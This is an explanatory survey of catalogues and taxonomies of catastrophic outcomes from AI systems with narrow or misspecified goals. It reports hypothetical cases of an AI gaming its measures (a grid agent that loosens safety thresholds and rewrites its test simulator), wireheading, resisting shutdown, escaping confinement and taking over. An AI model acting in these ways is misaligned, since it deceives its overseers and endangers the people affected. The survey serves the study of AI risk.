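# Catalogues of outcomes from advanced AI pursuing narrow objectives

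## Narrow objectives, proxies and outcomes

Since at least 2003, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have compiled lists of what might happen if a very capable AI system pursued a goal that captures only part of what people want. In some entries, everyone dies as a side effect of the system's work. In others, people live on as captives, or sedated, or in a world that is better in some ways and much worse in others. The entries are thought experiments about systems more powerful than any that exist, but far less capable systems can also have incomplete goals, and the problem is easier to see in them.

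*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The utility company wants a reliable and safe grid. Nobody can fully specify that goal, so the company scores the agent on two things it can check: the number of outages, and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The agent now scores very well on both measures, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

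The objective in this story is the scoring rule. It is a narrow objective, meaning that it scores only some of the things its designers care about. The number of outages is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the reliability the company wants. The objective is also misspecified, because the highest-scoring results are not the ones the company would choose. A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because doing so helps with a final goal. If few outages and passed tests are the agent's final goal, then rewriting the simulator is an instrumental goal, because its only use to the agent is to keep the scores up.

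A proxy can be safe to optimize if its error is small for every plan the system could carry out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives a simple bound. If the score of every such plan differs from its true value by at most ε, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan available, because the score can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. But designers usually know the error only for plans that somebody has tried, and a system that searches hard for a high score will also search among the untried ones. For example, outages tracked reliability well enough while the thresholds stayed where engineers had put them.

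Some people object to talk of AI "goals" altogether. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, records the view that harm comes from human values imprinted into a model and that the AI has no goals of its own. Another respondent counted any harmful action outside human intention as pursuing a goal, however the goal came about. Something like this second usage is enough for the catalogues, but they need to be clear about where a goal is supposed to reside. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the criterion used in training, the instruction given in use, and the objective that best describes what the system does. Rewarding a system for something in training does not establish that it will maximise that reward afterwards.

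### How a system comes to pursue the wrong thing

The grid agent went wrong because its designers wrote the objective badly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to the gap between "what we say" and "what we mean". In its example, an AI has to design a rail network on which trains never crash, and it stops all the trains, which the instruction does not forbid.

A system trained on a good objective can still learn a different goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated landscape that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed between episodes. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong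 order. The agent followed that bot too and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1.

The reward in this experiment was sound, since it had only ever favoured the correct order, and the agent could still steer capably around obstacles. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the system to keep the abilities it needs for the intended goal while behaving in a way that fits some other goal. It does not require the system to represent the goal internally or want to reach it.

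The distinction matters in practice because rewriting the reward would not help the agent that follows the anti-expert, whose reward was already correct. More varied training helped in another of the group's experiments. An agent trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting protective shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned it reward. An agent trained on longer episodes, which included some stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

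Misuse occurs when somebody deliberately gives a system a harmful goal. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes it from unintended harm by the intent of the person who deploys the system. Its example of unintended harm is a customer-retention agent that is told to reduce cancellations, finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. A malicious operator could order the same messages, and the recipient might not be able to tell the difference. The philosopher Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned of a case in between, in which the builders of a very powerful AI might give it the limited goal of serving only themselves. That objective would be exactly what the builders wanted, though narrow from everyone else's point of view.

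The catalogues mostly concern badly written objectives and wrongly learned goals. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) identifies the same two problems, under the names "specification failures" and "generalisation gaps", in the wider literature on how AI systems come to have dangerous instrumental goals. Leaving misuse aside seems reasonable here. A system that carries out a murderer's instructions as intended is little evidence of how hard it is to state what one wants, and misuse requires different defences, namely control over who may use the system and for what.

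### Few goals, many abilities

A system with a narrow objective values few things, and is easy to confuse with narrow AI, which has few abilities. Bostrom's example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, a chess computer that was clever in a single domain. Narrow AI is usually contrasted with general-purpose AI, which Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes as models and systems that can perform a wide range of tasks in different contexts. The catalogues cover systems that have narrow objectives but can do almost anything.

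In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. People tend to expect wisdom to come with intelligence, but by intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends, which can be used even to count grains of sand. He allowed some exceptions. For instance, a mind with little memory could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

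The thesis is about what is possible, and it is weaker than readers sometimes think. It cannot be used to predict which goals a given training method will produce. Bostrom added that a simple goal would probably be easier to build than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

### Outcomes and pathways

Here, an outcome is the lasting state of the world at the end of a scenario, and a pathway is the chain of events that leads there. A blackout, for example, is an event on a pathway. If the power comes back and life returns to normal, the outcome is a world much like the present one.

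Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three extreme outcomes:

- Extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions and left survivors would not qualify.
- Irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. It need not be today's civilisation that they fail to rebuild.
- Permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over their future and any realistic means of regaining it. They may be numerous, healthy and rich.

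These outcomes can overlap, but a collapse need not end in extinction, and disempowerment need not involve either. Human populations live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an argument that AI could wreck the world's institutions needs a further step to show that everyone would die. An argument for collapse needs to explain why survivors could never rebuild, not just why they would fail to recover by a particular date. The outcomes also cannot be neatly ordered by number of deaths, because a catastrophe that killed a great many people might still allow recovery, while disempowerment might kill no one.

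Different pathways can lead to the same outcome. Disempowerment might come through an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against people's wishes, or through gradual delegation that nobody decides to make permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in a pathway needs its own argument. Evidence that a system games its objective supports the first step, but it is much weaker evidence that the harm would spread, that people would fail to stop it, or that the damage would last.

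Many bad results are far less severe than any of the three outcomes, so a measure of severity is useful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale with two reference points. Baseline value is how well things go, as the designer judges it, if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and is typically far lower. A robot that knocks over a vase produces a result just below baseline value, while an agent that undoes most of what past human effort has achieved produces one near orthogonal value.

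An equally capable but malicious agent would bring about something worse than orthogonal value. The authors compare indifference to people cutting down a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but arguably still much better for them than deliberate torture.

### The paperclip maximiser

The most familiar entry in the catalogues comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. As a result, its top goal is to make paperclips, and it transforms first the whole Earth and then "increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

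The origin of the example is disputed. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer*, an entry on an online forum much used for this discussion, credits the first mention to the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a mailing-list message from March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference some months later, but he must have written it earlier, so the dates don't clearly establish who had the idea first. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the example to be about learned goals, where the makers aim at one goal and the system's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to a human. Bostrom's text plainly describes a mistake in design. Because the same story is used to illustrate both misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, it is worth checking which one a given author means.

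Like most entries in the catalogues, the story has four parts: a goal, a level of capability, constraints the author assumes are absent, and an end state.

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes an agent whose utility (its measure of how good a result is) is directly proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Its utility has no upper limit, and nothing else counts towards it. Paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as they might about curing cancer. Bostrom argued in 2012 that limiting the goal might not stop an agent from acquiring ever more resources, since one that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use them to check repeatedly that it had made 32. His argument holds only if the extra checking sacrifices nothing that matters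 to the agent and no other action would be expected to serve its goal better.

Bostrom assumes a system that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The paperclip story only works if the system is highly capable. A clumsy paperclip maximiser would just be a nuisance in a factory, and a grid agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted, let alone cause a catastrophe. But the system may not have to be fully superintelligent. *Squiggle Maximizer* includes a variant in which society has already automated most of its work, and a much less capable system takes over the rest by some fairly specialised trick.

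These outcomes depend heavily on the absence of constraints on the AI. In 2003, Bostrom supposed that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rival and could thwart any attempt to interfere with its top goal. His later paper explains why it would resist such interference. Survival, an unchanged goal, better technology and more resources are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue them. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some of the leading arguments that people will lose control of AI depend on it.

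Bostrom himself attached conditions to the claim that an agent would seek more resources. An agent without an easy way to gather resources may not find expansion worth the effort, and one that faces competitors of similar power may find the resources already taken. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an incentive to resist shutdown in an idealised model falls well short of showing that a real system would try to resist and succeed. The paperclip story assumes that the agent is unopposed. Without that assumption, it describes a conflict that either side might win.

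Bostrom's scenario ends with the planet, and later much of space, given over to making paperclips. He does not mention anyone dying, but readers naturally infer extinction because people need the same planet. Arun questions a different inference, that an AI with an empty goal would produce an empty world. He suggests that relentless paperclip production might generate exploration, conflict, evolution and perhaps even culture as side effects, although he agrees that the result would plainly be catastrophic for humanity.

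Changing one component at a time shows how much each contributes. The grid agent also has a narrow goal, but its reach is limited, and engineers who notice the loosened thresholds can restore them. Bostrom's paper instead changes only the goal, to one that people might now endorse, and leaves the AI as powerful and unopposed as before. The AI achieves this goal, and the result is what Bostrom calls a false utopia, in which things essential to human flourishing are permanently lost.

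## The published catalogues and how they sort outcomes

One of the earliest catalogues, Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (2003), is a joke modelled on tabletop role-playing games, in which a player who fails very badly rolls dice and looks up the consequences in a table. Here the players have tried and failed to build a Friendly AI, a superintelligence that acts on humane values. They roll three ten-sided dice and look up the total among 28 entries, numbered 3 to 30.

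On a 3, the AI treats every spoken request as a wish and grants it literally. On a 7, it behaves as each person expects it to, which may be quite different from what that person wants. On a 5, the majority decides everything, but the AI counts animals, plants and complex machines as voters. On an 18, it carries out whatever a majority of the United Nations General Assembly approves, in spirit as well as letter. On a 26, it never hurts anyone and punishes disruptive people with tickling and extra homework.

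Before an AI can "do what people want", somebody has to decide who counts as a person, whose wishes take priority, and whether to go by what people say, what they expect or what they would prefer after reflection. In entry 18 the AI works perfectly, and the failure, if it is one, is in the choice of whom it should obey.

In entry 22, which is much darker, what the programmers took for simple negative feedback during training was unbearable suffering. The people the AI imagined while learning about society were also real, and each died when the AI stopped imagining them. They outnumbered all the humans who have ever lived by a thousand to one. In the entry's words, "Aside from that, everything worked fine." A catalogue that recorded only the final state of the world would list this outcome as a success.

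None of the 28 entries states that everyone dies, although entry 8, in which the AI sucks all human souls into a red sphere in orbit, comes close. This is probably because the premise has the players at least aiming at something good. Because dice determine the outcome, this is also the only catalogue with a probability for every entry. The most likely totals are 16 and 17, at 7.5% each. On a 16, the AI explodes and injures anyone within 30 metres. On a 17, it makes a dramatic announcement and then, as far as anyone can tell, nothing happens.

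### Sorting by what went wrong

Yudkowsky's entries come in no particular order. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted dangerous systems by when they became dangerous and what made them so. A system can turn dangerous before or after deployment, and there are four kinds of cause, which gives eight cells:

- On purpose. Before deployment, a military builds a robot soldier or an insider sabotages the code. After deployment, a hacker flips a sign in the objective, and a system meant to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases.
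- By mistake. Before deployment, the designers give the system goals that disregard human safety. After deployment, it mishears a command or builds excessive infrastructure for a trivial goal.
- Environment. Before deployment, people extract a complete AI from an alien radio signal. After deployment, a cosmic ray flips the single bit that kept the system friendly.
- Independently. A system that improves itself develops goals of its own along the way. Once it is superhuman, it may take to wireheading, which means stimulating or altering the signal that measures its success instead of achieving anything.

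Most stories about narrow objectives belong under "by mistake". Yampolskiy thought deliberate malevolence was the greater danger, because someone who sets out to build an evil AI can include every other kind of fault in it.

Yampolskiy's scheme is useful for deciding where to put safeguards. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, used it as the starting point for its own classification of causes. Under Yampolskiy's scheme, the repository classifies a person's use of a language model to write fake political news as deliberate harm after deployment.

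But a single cell can contain very different outcomes. Among the mistakes that appear after deployment, Yampolskiy lists a system that transcribes "recognize speech" as "wreck a nice beach", a guardian AI that protects people so strictly that they lose their free will, and an AI that kills people to simplify its model of the world. This variety follows from the scheme's purpose, which *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes as covering every path to a dangerous system, however unlikely and however mild or severe the damage.

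### AI power and the source of agency

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, regard Yampolskiy's matrix as a less detailed version of their own. They use eight levels of AI power in place of his two stages, and ten sources of agency in place of his four causes. A source of agency is whoever or whatever acts to bring the disaster about. They chose power because it roughly tracks time, and so indicates how long people have to prepare. They chose agency because it shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole, or the AI itself.

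The levels follow a baseline story in which AI grows steadily more powerful until one system starts to improve itself. That system turns on its makers (the "treacherous turn"), is first confined and later in hiding, and then takes over as a "singleton", a single power that controls the world. The table below summarizes the ten sources of agency under Turchin and Denkenberger's five groups.

| Level of AI | Human agency | AI's errors and bugs | Relationship between AI and humans | Many agents | No agency |
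|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI, now | Accident in critical infrastructure; AI in dangerous biotechnology; decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI | – | – | Unemployment | AI helps develop other weapons of mass destruction |
| Robotic brains | Wrong command to a robot army; swarms of killer drones; early adoption of untested AI | Self-improving ransomware | – | An economy that grows without people | Super-addictive drug; other catastrophes go uncontrolled |
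| Human-level AI | – | – | – | Robots replace people | Non-sentient simulations replace people |
| Treacherous turn | – | – | AI kills people to dominate the world; doomsday weapon for blackmail | – | – |
| Jailed AI | – | – | AI causes a catastrophe in order to escape | – | – |
| Hidden AI | – | – | AI uses human atoms as material | – | – |
| Singleton AI | – | AI halts | Paperclip maximiser; smile maximiser; evil AI | Cold war between two AIs | "Ignorant AI" |
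| Galactic AI | – | Late-stage philosophical problems | – | Attack by an alien AI | – |

The full grid has 80 cells and 26 examples. Some gaps are natural, since a human typing error matters less once an AI controls the galaxy. Others may exist only because nobody has thought of a scenario for them yet.

Turchin and Denkenberger put the paperclip maximiser and the smile maximiser in adjacent cells. People built the smile maximiser to make them happy and told it to measure happiness by counting smiles, so it covers the universe in printed smiley faces. The two are classified separately because the paperclip maximiser's goal is unrelated to human values, while the smile maximiser has misinterpreted them. Both belong to the singleton level, where an AI has become powerful enough to carry out its goal.

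Turchin and Denkenberger argue that at the levels just below, a paperclip maximiser, a smile maximiser and a truly benevolent AI would behave in almost the same way. Each would be only slightly more capable than people, its owners could still switch it off, and rivals might be about to appear. They guess that about 100 teams are working on general AI and are spread evenly within two years of one another, so their successes would come about seven days apart. An AI in that position might choose a quick and brutal route to safety over an elegant one. A benevolent AI might do less harm while gaining power, but only if this did not endanger its final success.

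The seven-day figure is very rough, and the argument relies on instrumental convergence. If the argument is right, however, a catalogue organised by the AI's final goal will miss a class of disasters, and giving the AI a better goal would do less to prevent them than one might expect.

Other entries concern systems that fail when they are most powerful. An AI that controls the world's infrastructure might halt because of a bug or because it concludes that its goals are arbitrary, and everything that depends on it would stop too. Turchin and Denkenberger think this is unlikely, but they include it because hardly anyone else has considered it. They call a risk "orphaned" if it appears in the literature but is no longer discussed, sometimes just because it is unfashionable.

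They count "several dozen" scenarios and leave estimating their relative probabilities to future work. They define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation, which excludes Yudkowsky's entry 22. They also explicitly set aside s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), pain inside computer simulations, the distortion of human values, and unemployment.

They don't keep strictly to this boundary. The grid has a cell for unemployment, and the discussion of deliberately evil AI mentions torture and s-risks. Still, because the definition makes extinction the worst outcome officially in scope, the grid's layout doesn't indicate that an AI that keeps people alive could be worse than one that kills them.

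### Sorting by the world that results

In *Superintelligence survey* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that people should ask what they want to happen and try to create it, rather than passively ask what will happen as though the future were already fixed. The survey accompanied his book *Life 3.0*, and he published the answers of the first 14,866 people to take it.

Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises the book's 12 scenarios, many of which describe how people and AI live together. In "Libertarian Utopia", they coexist peacefully under property rights. A "Benevolent Dictator" enforces strict rules that most people think are good. A "Protector God" makes people happy but hides so well that many doubt it exists. An "Enslaved God" is a superintelligence that people confine and use for good or ill. In four scenarios, nobody builds a superintelligence. In one of these,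 "Egalitarian Utopia", people abolish property and guarantee everyone an income, and according to Innovation Vista's summary of the book, they lack the incentive to build one. In the other three, a surveillance state bans the research, society returns to pre-technological life, or humanity destroys itself first.

Tegmark's scenarios distinguish outcomes partly by how people feel about their fate. AI replaces humanity in both "Conquerors" and "Descendants", so sorting by survival alone would group them together. The conquerors get rid of people as a threat or a waste of resources, while the descendants allow them a graceful exit and leave them feeling as proud as parents of a gifted child.

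Coarser groupings lose this information. SuperSummary's study guide divides the 12 scenarios into peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. Innovation Vista places the "Zookeeper" scenario under peaceful coexistence, although the people in it feel like zoo animals and lament their condition.

The scenarios are much less informative about causes. Conn's summary mentions the AI's goal in only a few of them. In the rest, a reader cannot tell whether the AI had a badly written objective, learned the wrong one, or did what its makers intended.

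*60+ Possible Futures*, a LessWrong post that draws partly on Tegmark's scenarios, is much longer, with 73 entries. It sorts them first by whether anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. In 22 entries nobody does, because people prevent it, go extinct in another way, take a different path, or run into some stranger obstacle. In the 51 futures with AGI, people die in 8 and survive in the rest. Life is "somewhat normal" in 23 of those they survive, people become very different humans in 11, and "the universe gets optimized" in 9.

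These counts depend on how many variants people thought of, so they don't show how likely the outcomes are. For example, two of the eight deadly futures are the same paperclip story, differing only in whether the AI is conscious and can enjoy its paperclips.

The list includes a scenario only if it does not overlap substantially with an existing one and the author gives it a subjective probability of at least 0.01%. This threshold is so low that all 73 entries at the minimum would together account for less than 1% of the total probability, and the list does not show how to distribute the rest. Readers have to assign their own probabilities, which is one of the two uses the author suggests for the list. The other is choosing which futures to aim for.

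The catalogue's headings sort outcomes by whether people survive and how much they change, but not by whether anyone would want to live in the result. An AI that tortures billions of copies of people forever is listed under survival, in the same category as an AI that fills the universe with simulated paradises. A future that locks in the values of 2027, to humanity's later regret, is in the same group as one in which humanity gets its best possible future.

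*Ranking the endgames of AI development* asks 11 yes-or-no questions about the future and arranges them as a tree that ends in 12 outcomes, ranked by the author's own preference. Its author was dissatisfied with arguments that allow only two outcomes, one in which people align AI and live happily and one in which everyone dies. The top-ranked outcome is a world in which society controls well-behaved AI and also respects animals and possibly sentient machines. "Everyone dies" ranks tenth. The two outcomes ranked lower are a world in which most people would prefer to be dead and one in which the AI deliberately maximises human suffering, perhaps because somebody reversed a sign in its objective.

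Most of the questions come with a definition, and several with a numerical threshold. A catastrophe is major if humanity has not regained its present level of technology after 100 years. AI counts as centralised if ten companies or fewer have practically sole influence over its use. A world has positive value if more than half the people in it would, on reflection and without drugs, prefer being alive to being dead.

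The thresholds let readers argue about particular cases, but they don't always match the labels. "Everyone dies" requires the population to fall by more than 99.9% within a century of the takeover, which could leave about eight million of today's population alive. This would not count as extinction under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, which allows no survivors, though the ranking's author expects the population to keep falling in most such worlds.

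### Asking what each step would require

Sienicki and Sienicki describe few concrete scenarios. They start with three extreme outcomes, which are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and ask what someone would have to show to connect an AI failure to one of them. In their failure-mode analysis, a failure can have four kinds of origin: a misaligned AI acting on its own, human misuse, organisational failure, and competition that pushes developers to deploy too early.

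For a sudden disaster, they describe a chain of six transitions: a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe results, survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and one of the extreme outcomes follows. Disempowerment can happen without a catastrophe if people gradually hand over important decisions and cannot take them back.

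Each transition needs its own evidence. For example, models of interdependent networks show that a failure in one network can cascade into another, which supports the step in which harm spreads but not the claim that the survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki regard the last step, from severe disruption to permanent loss, as the most uncertain part of the argument.

They also set out how the probabilities would fit together. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let E be the event that at least one of the three extreme outcomes occurs. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three, given that C has happened. Then

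P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

This formula follows from the rules of probability and has no numbers assigned to its terms. Its main use is to prevent omissions. The last term covers gradual disempowerment, which is easy to leave out of a list of disasters.

The formula also shows why Q is a poor measure of safety on its own. Suppose that ten catastrophes each have a 1% chance of happening, that at most one can happen, and that people would recover from eight of them. Q is then 80%, and the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 2%. If a safety measure rules out six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the other two, Q falls to 67% even though the risk of permanent loss has halved to 1%.

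### One case in every scheme

The catalogues differ in what they sort by, so their totals are not comparable.

| Catalogue | Sorting principle | Number of entries | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | None; a dice total picks the entry | 28 | Only those of the dice |
| Yampolskiy | When the AI became dangerous, and from what cause | 8 cells, most with several examples | None |
| Tegmark | How people and AI live together, if superintelligence arrives at all | 12 | None |
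| Turchin and Denkenberger | Power of the AI, and source of agency | "Several dozen", 26 of them in the grid | None |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | Whether AGI exists, whether people survive, and how much changes | 73 | A minimum of 0.01% for each entry |
| *Ranking the endgames of AI development* | 11 yes-or-no questions, then the author's preference | 12 | None |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Origin, steps and permanent outcome | 3 outcomes, 4 kinds of origin | A formula without numbers |

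A case from Turchin and Denkenberger illustrates the practical effect of these differences. A singleton that is not hostile to people moves its activities into space and leaves behind some kind of guardian to stop them from building a rival AI. For a while, life goes on much as it does now, though without a future in space. Then the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which cut off the Earth's sunlight.

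The case belongs among the failures of a non-aligned singleton in its source's own scheme. But the grid also lists an "Ignorant AI" on the same level, under "no agency", with no explanation. The term may well mean an AI that ignores people, in which case the case fits both categories.

Yudkowsky's table has no entry for it. The nearest is number 20, in which the AI works for an hour and then stops answering.

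In Yampolskiy's taxonomy, the classification depends on why the AI seeks so much energy, which the story doesn't explain. If its designers gave it a goal that took no account of people, the case is a mistake before deployment. If the AI built excessive infrastructure for a modest task, the case is a mistake after deployment. If the AI needed the energy to keep improving itself, the outcome arose independently. If a hacker changed the AI's goal, the outcome was caused on purpose.

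The closest match in Tegmark's catalogue is "Conquerors", but those AIs decide to get rid of humanity, while this one has decided only to keep humanity from building a competitor. Until the sky darkens, the world looks more like Tegmark's "Gatekeeper", in which a superintelligence interferes only as much as necessary to prevent the creation of another.

The case also changes groups over time in *60+ Possible Futures*. The early years fit "Far far away AI", a "somewhat normal" future in which the AI pursues its goals in another galaxy and steps in only to prevent competition. Once the light goes, the case belongs with the futures in which people die. The entry there that best fits the mechanism has AIs ignoring people until too few resources remain for humans, but it involves many competing AIs and this story has only one.

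In the tree of endgames, the outcome depends on how fast the AI builds the collectors. If they cut off enough light to kill more than 99.9% of people within a century of the takeover, the outcome is "Everyone dies". If construction takes 300 years, or the AI leaves a gap, it may count as "AI Tyranny", in which people live on in worse conditions than today. "Major Catastrophe" could also apply, since it can include disasters caused by AI.

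Before classifying this case, Sienicki and Sienicki would want to know how the AI became able to build the collectors, why nobody could stop it, and why no one could survive in the dark or restore the light. The case might also reach one of their extreme outcomes, permanent disempowerment, long before the first collector goes up. That would happen if people had already lost any realistic way to influence or replace the AI.

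Sorting the story by cause requires knowing why the AI acted as it did, and sorting it by result requires knowing how much sunlight is left and when the outcome is observed. The original story specifies none of this, which is typical of the catalogues, whose entries are often only two or three sentences long.

### Gaps and overlaps

None of the catalogues can claim to contain every scenario, and most of their authors say so. Turchin and Denkenberger write that theirs probably omits some of the most serious risks. They also deliberately left out some uses of narrow AI to avoid giving terrorists ideas. Readers expanded *60+ Possible Futures* through its comments, adding an AI that adopts a major religion, one that moves into a physical reality beyond human comprehension, and a small group that uses AI to seize power. None of the catalogues contains a formal proof that it is complete, though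 Yampolskiy ended his taxonomy by stressing the importance of such a proof, according to *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019).

It is much easier to make a complete set of categories than a complete set of scenarios. A tree of yes-or-no questions, like the one in *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, can cover every possible future, provided each question has a clear answer. Yampolskiy achieves something similar with "environment", which he describes as a category for miscellaneous cases. But a category can exist without anyone having thought about what might be in it. Drawing the tree for the ranking revealed several new possibilities, which is perhaps the best argument for the exercise.

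The categories also overlap. Yampolskiy says that most of the problems he lists would fit in several cells, and he put each where it seemed most likely to occur. The ranking's author expects many worlds to be ambiguous, and would say that several endgames are happening at once in a world where life differs greatly from place to place. One reader questioned whether some of the endgames were stable enough to count as endings, since a misaligned AI that has not taken over might do so later and a civilisation might recover from a catastrophe. The author replied that the categories should cover states that last for centuries or millennia, not necessarily for ever.

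*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* treats overlap between categories as an advantage, because someone who devises a safeguard for every category has more than one chance to catch each danger. Overlap is a problem for estimating probabilities, since a reader who gave each of the 73 futures a percentage and added them up would count some worlds twice. A commenter on that list suggested that the real future would be a hybrid of several entries, with some people enhanced, some simulated and some left behind.

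Yampolskiy later moved away from putting each failure in a single category. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) tags each failure by its consequences, the degree of human intention behind it, how preventable it was, and the stage of development at which it arose. The scheme classes the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010 as both accidental and malicious, because trading programs were unprepared for large trades that somebody had placed strategically. A failure can also have mixed consequences. In the paper's example, a superintelligence that enslaved people in boot camps might keep them in excellent physical health but terrible emotional condition. Tags describe such a case better than a choice between "survive" and "die", though Scott and Yampolskiy accept that judgements about intention and preventability will always be partly subjective.

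## Goals met to the letter with destructive results

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains one of the most influential catalogues, a list of three malignant failure modes. These are ways for an AI project to fail that involve an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Most failed projects are benign by comparison. They run out of money or produce a system that does very little. A malignant failure leaves no chance of a second attempt, and it can only happen after a project has largely succeeded, since only a very competent AI could do so much damage.

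A badly designed AI could still be very competent if the mistake is in its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, which Katja Grace wrote for an online reading group on the book, compares such a mistake to typing the wrong address into a satellite navigation device, which then gives good directions to the wrong place. A mistake in the device's wiring, by contrast, would probably stop it from working at all.

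### The three failure modes

- Perverse instantiation happens when an AI finds a way of satisfying its final goal that violates the intentions of the people who defined the goal.
- Infrastructure profusion happens when an AI turns a large share of the available resources into equipment that serves its goal, at people's expense.
- Mind crime happens when an AI's computations contain minds that matter morally, such as detailed simulations of people, and the AI mistreats them.

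The three failures differ mainly in where the harm lies. In a perverse instantiation, people object to the outcome that satisfies the goal. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* gives the example of Ultron, a film villain that wants to save the world by eradicating humanity. In infrastructure profusion, people might be delighted with the result, such as a correct proof of a theorem, but the harm comes from what the AI used up to get it. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an example. Mind crime is also a side effect, but it happens inside the computation, so an observer might see a well-behaved AI achieving a sensible goal.

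People use AI partly because it finds solutions they had not thought of, and many of these surprises are welcome. An AI can also produce a perverse solution without intending mischief. The AI in Bostrom's examples just does whatever best satisfies its goal, unlike genies in stories, who often twist a wish on purpose.

Infrastructure profusion does not require a desire for power either. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes, objected that AI doom stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. On this view, natural selection gave some humans a desire to dominate, and a machine would have no reason to share it. Pinker's premise that being smart is different from wanting something is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But if instrumental convergence holds, an AI could take resources without wanting to dominate anyone.

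Bostrom's main example of mind crime is an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then destroys the simulations. The AI might also threaten to harm simulated people as blackmail, or copy outsiders so that the originals cannot be sure whether they are simulations themselves. One member of the reading group questioned whether mind crime is malignant in Bostrom's sense, since it doesn't stop actual humans from living their lives and could easily happen twice. Another regarded entry 22 of Yudkowsky's table, in which the AI's imagined people were real and died, as a qualified success. That reader thought the enormous benefits would outweigh the deaths, as long as the AI stopped once it was mature enough to see the problem. Mind crime best fits Bostrom's definition of malignant if it continues on a scale large enough to ruin the value of the future.

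Wireheading is a kind of perverse instantiation in Bostrom's scheme, and it is a risk when an AI's final goal is to maximise its reward signal. Animals also pursue internal states such as pleasure, but they usually have to act in the outside world to get them. An AI with access to its own workings could increase its reward signal directly.

A wireheaded AI can still be dangerous, even though it already has the signal it was pursuing. If its goal favours a signal that lasts longer, it has a reason to guard its hardware and power supply against every conceivable threat, which could lead to infrastructure profusion. An AI whose goal is to make actual paperclips has no reason to wirehead, because altering the signal would not make any.

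### Making people smile

Bostrom illustrates perverse instantiation with a goal that the programmers try to repair.

| Final goal | How the AI satisfies it |
|---|---|
| "Make us smile" | It paralyses people's facial muscles so that they beam constantly |
| "Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles" | It stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| "Make us happy" | It implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres |

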